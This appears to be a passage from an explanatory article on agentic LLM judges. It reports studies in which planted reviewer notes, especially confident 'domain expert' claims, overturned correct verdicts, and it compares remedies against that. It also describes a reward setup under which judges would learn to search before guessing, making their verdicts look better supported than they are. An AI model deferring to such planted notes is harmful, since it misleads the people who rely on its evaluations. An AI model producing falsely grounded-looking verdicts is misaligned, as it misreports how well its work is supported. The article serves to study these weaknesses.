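The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they took more steps, while the open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. Difficult tasks probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt, so the Claude result doesn't prove that extra investigation made those judges easier to mislead.

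The wording of the note mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which types of error an agent had made. A note claiming that the work contained certain errors had about two to three times the effect of a note asking the judge to check for them. Claims from a "domain expert" had about twice the effect of claims from another LLM judge. In the main test, a much weaker note, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned about 11% of correct verdicts.

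Preference labelling can introduce similar hints. Skywork's judges, for example, read a guideline that an LLM had drafted for each pair. If such a guideline wrongly implies that the 23:40 train is correct, a judge might find the right timetable and still choose the wrong response. Brown and colleagues did not test preference pairs, so the size of the effect on preference labels is unknown.

### Can instructions fix the problem?

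Brown and colleagues tested four remedies with Sonnet. Since the note could also correct a mistake, they measured both kinds of change.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Tell the judge not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Give it advice based on its past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Require evidence for each part of the task | 16% | 19% |
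| Have a second pass audit each failing verdict | 16% | 29% |

The simplest remedy, the instruction, worked best, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. It can still improve accuracy overall. Suppose a judge is right on 75 of 100 tasks and then receives a note contradicting each verdict. At the rates in the table, the judge would be right on about 69 tasks without the instruction and 74 with it. The instruction would be less useful if the notes came from reviewers who were usually right.

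Brown and colleagues knew what kind of note the judge would see when they wrote the two best remedies, so those remedies might work less well against an unfamiliar kind. Requiring evidence helped little, probably because the judges often already had the evidence but gave it less weight than the expert's supposed opinion.

Agents that search to answer questions can have a related weakness. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) argues that agents trained with current methods can ignore good evidence and guess from memory. Its remedy is to reward reasoning steps that depend on the retrieved passages. A similar reward might help a judge that ignores what it finds. It would be less useful in the database example, where Sonnet used the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

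### Unreliable or missing sources

The web contains many bad sources besides false expert reviews. OpenReward's tests avoid most of them because it searches only Wikipedia and collections of research papers. Its copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, so it also can't check most newer facts. Themis usually changed its preference when researchers altered a tool's output, which shows why a judge also needs to question its sources.

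Sometimes the judge can't open the page it needs. In one of Brown and colleagues' tasks, an agent claimed that the director Ari Aster's list of favourite films on the Criterion website included *Fanny and Alexander*. The site blocked the judge, Sonnet, which decided that the claim was plausible and passed the work. When Sonnet was given a note saying that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film was missing and correctly failed the work. About a third of the helpful changes in the study came from better investigation of this kind.

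A developer can use fixed rules, rather than another model's opinion, to check whether a judge looked in the right places. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) proposes such rules for the evidence an agent must consult. For instance, an agent that claims nobody wrote a report after an incident must have searched the places where such a report would be. In one case, an agent never opened the document its answer depended on, and GroundEval gave the answer 0 out of 1, while two LLM judges gave it at least 0.85.

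The same rules could require a judge to open the current timetable before it chooses a train time. They would not have caught Sonnet's mistake in the database example, because Sonnet consulted the right evidence before giving the wrong verdict. Flynt also excludes style and subjective quality from the rules, because those don't depend on which documents an agent opened.

### When the facts do not decide the comparison

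Liu and colleagues suggest that agents could reduce annotation bias. Their suggestion is most convincing when a judge lacks a fact it can look up or calculate. The evidence is much weaker for prompts with several valid answers.

In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks how foreign influences shaped Romania's culture. One response discusses several influences in prose, and the other lists five under numbered headings. RM-R1 chose the list for its structure. OpenReward searched Wikipedia, found material on Slavic influences that agreed with the prose response, and chose that response because it was more detailed. The dataset's label matched OpenReward's choice. But the search found no error in the list, so the choice still depended largely on whether the reader wanted detail or a clear structure.

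A vague criterion can leave the verdict open even when the judge has all the facts. In another of Brown and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to identify five musical instruments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. As the judge, Sonnet passed the work in two of three runs. When given a note saying that the work was incomplete, it failed the work all three times, although it consulted the same museum record and Wikipedia article as before. More searching would not show whether the task's writer would accept the name of the broader family.

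Training can hide this problem. Both OpenReward and TIR-Judge have to pick a winner, so neither can learn to call a pair a tie. Suppose their training data included pairs like Pebble and Smoke, with winners chosen at random. Under OpenReward's rule, a guess would earn an average of 0.5 points without a search and up to 0.75 with a search that counted as suitable. The judge would learn to search before guessing, which would make its verdicts look better supported than they were. TIR-Judge's rule would discourage pointless tool use if the pair were classed as general helpfulness, but the judge would still have to guess.

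Unstated needs are different, because the missing information may exist somewhere. For the tipping question, an agent might find the user's city in an earlier conversation. You et al. found that few agentic judges keep and reuse information from earlier cases. They also warn that stored information can expose private details or lead a judge to apply one user's standards to another.

If the city is unavailable, an agent can help most by reporting that the verdict depends on it. A developer could then ask the user, label the pair separately for each city or leave it out of the training data.
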